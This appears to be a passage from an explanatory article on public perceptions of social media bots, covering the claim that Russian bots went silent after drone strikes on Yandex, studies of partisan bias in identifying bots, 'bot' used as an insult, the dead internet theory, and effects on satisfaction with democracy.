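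Schroeder and colleagues recommend testing swarm detectors in simulations, and the simulated swarm could be fairly realistic, because a real one would also consist of language models. They also hope simulations will show the limits of a swarm's power to persuade. Those results would depend on how the simulated audience reacts, so researchers would first need to check its reactions against those of real people who had seen the same posts.

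## What people believe about bots, and what that belief does

Bots can affect people who have never encountered one, because people act on what they believe about the accounts around them. In October 2026, Ukrainian drones struck data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian technology company. A chart showing a steep fall in automated internet traffic went viral, and many social media users concluded that Russia's propaganda bots had gone offline. Raw Story's *'They’re all gone!' White House 'bot' supporters AWOL after Russian data center hit* (2026) reported that few supporters had replied to a White House post, and that critics took this to mean the usual supporters were bots. Watson (2026), in *Ukraine did not Stop the Russian Bots*, quotes a member of the European Parliament who suspected that online support for the AfD, a German far-right party, also came from bots.

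The chart was genuine, but *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?* (DiResta, 2026) found no evidence that Ukrainian strikes on Yandex had silenced propaganda accounts. Much of the apparent confirmation came from anecdotes about how social media felt, DiResta notes in a passage quoted in *Evidence Does Not Show Decreased Russian Propaganda After Ukrainian Strikes on Yandex* (Heer, 2026). The fall in the chart may partly reflect Yandex's search crawlers, which never post anything. Experts interviewed for *Russian bots and influence operations 'weren't disrupted by Ukraine strikes'* (Combs, 2026) said people had started to "see what they wanted to see" in the data.

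DiResta thinks the story appealed to people partly because it let them believe their political opponents weren't real. Heer worries that blaming foreign campaigns for online hostility makes it harder to deal with the many hostile users who are neighbours.

### How many bots people think there are

The Ukrainian site Texty.org.ua linked the episode to Indiana University research on how people perceive bots. Its October 2026 article restated a 2023 paper and added no new data. The paper describes two experiments with 964 people recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks.

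Each participant labelled 20 Twitter profiles, half of them bot-like, as bots or humans without learning whether they were right. They answered the same questions before and after this task.

| Average answer | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of social media accounts that are bots | 31.9% | 37.8% |
| Bots' influence on oneself (1 to 5) | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Bots' influence on average users (1 to 5) | 3.1 | 3.5 |
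| Confidence in recognising bots (1 to 7) | 4.8 | 4.2 |

The researchers concluded that people overestimate the number of bots, since even Elon Musk put Twitter's share at only about 20%. They are probably right, but nobody knows the true share across social media, and participants may have counted any fake profile as a bot.

The increase after the task is harder to interpret because half of the profiles were bot-like, so someone who noticed many bots had some reason to raise their estimate. The study also had no control group that answered twice without seeing the profiles, so repeating the questions may have changed some answers.

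Participants thought bots influenced other people much more than themselves, a common pattern that psychologists call the third-person effect. The gap widened slightly after the task. Confidence was a poor predictor of how well people recognised bots, and those whose confidence rose the most did worse.

In the larger experiment, with 656 people, the share who wanted much stricter rules on bots rose from 27.1% to 38.6%. People who came to see others as more vulnerable, or who lost confidence in their own judgement, tended to move towards stricter rules. A higher estimate of the number of bots did not predict such a move. Together, these factors explained less than 5% of the variation in how people's support changed.

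### Opponents look more like bots

People are also more likely to suspect an account of being a bot if they disagree with it. *Political bot bias in the perception of online discourse* (Schweitzer, Dobson and Waytz, 2023) reports four studies with 1,986 Americans. In three of them, Democrats and Republicans rated how likely it was that bots had written political tweets.

The table gives the gap between the two parties' ratings as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A d of 0.46 means the average Republican was more suspicious of the liberal tweets than about 68% of Democrats were.

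| Tweets | Republicans more suspicious of liberal tweets | Democrats more suspicious of conservative tweets |
|---|---:|---:|
| Replies to political tweets (2019) | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Tweets from real accounts (August 2021) | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Tweets disputing election results (October 2021) | 0.10, not significant | 0.64 |

Schweitzer and colleagues drew half of their real tweets from Russia's Internet Research Agency and classed those tweets as written by bots. Because the agency's staff ran most of its fake American accounts by hand, the study can't show how well people recognise automation. It still shows the partisan gap, since people from both parties rated the same tweets.

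In the fourth study, 500 people read a tweet praising a politician from the other party. Those who were told a bot had posted it trusted its message less than those who were told a human had (1.7 versus 3.0 out of 7, d = 0.94). They also thought it less worthy of serious consideration. But the bot group had first seen many accounts post the identical tweet, so part of their distrust may have been a reaction to the coordination.

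*Not our kind of crowd!* (2025) tested whether partisanship also leads to mistakes. In its first study, of 452 Twitter users, Democrats and Republicans each considered the other side more vulnerable to bots. The effect sizes (Cohen's f, where 0.4 is conventionally considered large) were 0.46 for ratings of Democrats and 0.54 for ratings of Republicans.

In the second study, 619 people had to tell bot profiles from human ones. The next table shows the chance that a typical participant would call each kind of profile a bot, calculated from the statistical model in the *Not Our Kind of Crowd!* appendix.

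| Profile | Republican participant | Democratic participant |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pro-Republican bot | 33% | 46% |
| Pro-Democrat bot | 32% | 21% |
| Pro-Republican human | 22% | 33% |
| Pro-Democrat human | 26% | 15% |

Democrats had about 1.7 times the odds Republicans had of mistaking a pro-Republican human for a bot, and Republicans had about twice the odds Democrats had of mistaking a pro-Democrat human for one. These estimates are based on only six bot profiles and six human profiles, so other profiles might give different results.

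Democrats suspected opponents more but were no better at telling which of them were bots. They caught 46% of pro-Republican bots and 21% of pro-Democrat ones, but their rate of false accusations differed in about the same proportion, at 33% for pro-Republican accounts and 15% for pro-Democrat ones. Participants also tried to avoid interacting with bots, so judgements like these would lead them to avoid some real opponents while talking to bots on their own side.

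### "Bot" as an insult

On Twitter, people have often used the word "bot" against accounts that were probably human. Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner (2023), in *You are a Bot!*, used a language model to find about 9 million accusations of being a bot among English-language replies posted between 2007 and 2022. The words most closely associated with "bot" included "software", "script" and "machine" up to 2016, and "troll", "idiot" and "moron" from 2017.

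The reasons people accused accounts of being bots also changed. In the early years, people often accused accounts that repeated themselves, including companies that sent every unhappy customer the same reply. By 2021, 13 of the 20 largest groups of tweets that drew accusations were about political disputes, such as vaccination or Trump against Biden. In another large group, people were accusing each other of being bots. In a sample of 2,670 exchanges between Americans, most accusations went from left-leaning users to right-leaning ones.

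Assenmacher and colleagues also obtained Botometer scores for accounts that at least two people had directly accused of being bots. Most scored as human, and scores were much lower for accusations made from 2017 onwards. In that later period, the number of accusers was almost unrelated to an account's score (a correlation of 0.08).

Those scores may understate how often the accusers were right. Botometer can miss bots, and it can't score accounts that Twitter has already deleted, which probably included many of the most obvious bots. Still, the change in vocabulary doesn't depend on Botometer, and it suggests that many accusers weren't making a technical judgement.

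Calling critics "bots" gives people a way to dismiss them without answering them. Assenmacher and colleagues describe a study by Halperin of 525 comments on Israeli politicians' Facebook pages before the 2019 election. Some commenters used "bot" to belittle real right-wing users and deny that their views were legitimate.

### The dead internet theory

The original dead internet theory claims that bots and automated content have displaced most human activity online, and that governments or companies arranged this to control the public. A user called IlluminatiPirate set it out in 2021 on a small forum, Agora Road's Macintosh Cafe, building on earlier posts there and on the image board Wizardchan. IlluminatiPirate accused the US government of using AI to deceive the entire world. In September 2021, *The Atlantic* wrote about the theory, and YouTube videos spread it further.

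After ChatGPT came out, people increasingly used the phrase "dead internet theory" without implying a conspiracy. People now also use it loosely to mean that bots make most of what is online. In September 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he had never taken the theory that seriously but that there now seemed to be many Twitter accounts run by language models. In 2026 Hal Berghel described a "leaner" version of the theory, which keeps the concern about automated content and the resulting mistrust but leaves out the conspiracy.

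Web traffic is weak evidence even for the more modest version of the dead internet theory, because automated traffic includes crawlers, which don't post. The automated share has also barely changed, from the 52% Imperva reported in 2016 to Thales' 53% for 2025, so by this measure the internet would be about as "dead" as it was nine years earlier.

Measurements of text support the leaner version better, at least in some places. AI wrote a large minority of long posts on LinkedIn, but people posted many of those under their own names, and humans wrote nearly all the Reddit replies in Pangram's data. Bots can also overwhelm a single site. Digg, a link-sharing site relaunched in January 2026, closed two months later, citing an "unprecedented bot problem" among other reasons.

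No reliable measurement shows that bots make up most accounts, or get most of the views, on any major social network. The claim that bots are part of a single plot has even less support, because the known bot networks belong to rival governments, commercial operators and fraudsters with different aims.

### Satisfaction with democracy

People who think bots or lies have misled other voters may lose faith in elections even if few votes changed. The closest evidence concerns misinformation rather than bots. Nisbet, Mortenson and Li (2021) surveyed 2,474 Americans and found that those who thought misinformation had more influence on others were less satisfied with American democracy.

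Northwestern University's *New Research Shows Perceptions of Online Misinformation May Undermine Satisfaction with Democracy* describes a 2026 follow-up by Mortenson, Nisbet and Garrett. They surveyed about 670 Americans eight times around the 2020 election. When a person came to see misinformation as more widespread, or as more persuasive to others, their satisfaction with democracy tended to fall.

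This result is correlational, and someone already unhappy with an election may start to see more misinformation around it. The link with persuasiveness was strongest among liberals, and the researchers did not detect it among conservatives.

The team then ran an experiment with 2,177 people before the 2022 midterms. Four groups saw infographics about online election misinformation, and a control group saw none. The table shows how each group's satisfaction with democracy differed from the control group's. Satisfaction had a standard deviation of 1.8 points, so the largest difference was only about a fifth of a standard deviation.

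| The infographic described misinformation as | Difference in satisfaction |
|---|---:|
| Widespread and persuasive | −0.26 |
| Widespread but unpersuasive | −0.26 |
| Rare but persuasive | −0.15, not significant |
| Rare and unpersuasive | −0.38 |

The researchers had expected the reassuring message in the last row to raise satisfaction, but the group that received it was the least satisfied. Perhaps any mention of misinformation reminds people of what they dislike about politics, or perhaps participants distrusted a message that contradicted what they had heard.

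Participant selection may also have affected the result. Only people who saw an infographic had to pass a comprehension check. Judging by the published figures, roughly 37% of them dropped out or were excluded, compared with 17% of the control group. If careful readers were less satisfied with democracy to begin with, this selection could have produced some of the difference.

In another experiment, reported in *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse*, an alarmist warning about disinformation increased support for heavily restricting speech online. A balanced warning did not, and it made people see disinformation as less of a threat.

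These experiments give some support to Eady and colleagues' idea that the main effect of Russia's 2016 campaign was to convince Americans that it had worked, but none of them tested beliefs about that campaign.

### When suspicion makes sense

More suspicion may be a reasonable response to the spread of AI-written text, because people often fail to notice it. *SNS AI 봇, 친근할수록 더 못 알아본다”…탐지율 38% 불과* (김, 2026) reports that 1,722 participants in a test by the security company Surfshark recognised only about 40% of AI-written comments, and that friendly ones were harder to spot than hostile ones. IET reports that people in a University of Notre Dame experiment also struggled to identify AI-run accounts during political discussions on the social network Mastodon. In Zurich's Reddit experiment, no user said they suspected AI.

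The participants in *Not Our Kind of Crowd!* also mistook most bots for people. So someone can overestimate how many bots there are and still be too trusting of a bot they are talking to.

An accusation that an account is a bot is more likely to be right when bots are more common. Suppose someone judges 1,000 opponents' accounts and, like the Democrats who judged pro-Republican profiles in that study, flags 46% of the bots and 33% of the people. If 50 of the accounts are bots, about 7% of the accusations will be correct. If 300 are bots, about 37% will be correct, so most of the accused will still be people.

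Simple checks can misclassify both bots and real people. Fowler mentions a user who warns others to look at an account's age and follower count before replying. Most of the fox8 bots would have passed the age check because their accounts were over seven years old, while a real person who joined last month would fail it.

A reader can be cautious without working out which accounts are bots. If one operator could have written fifty similar replies, those replies are weak evidence of what the public thinks, whichever side they support.
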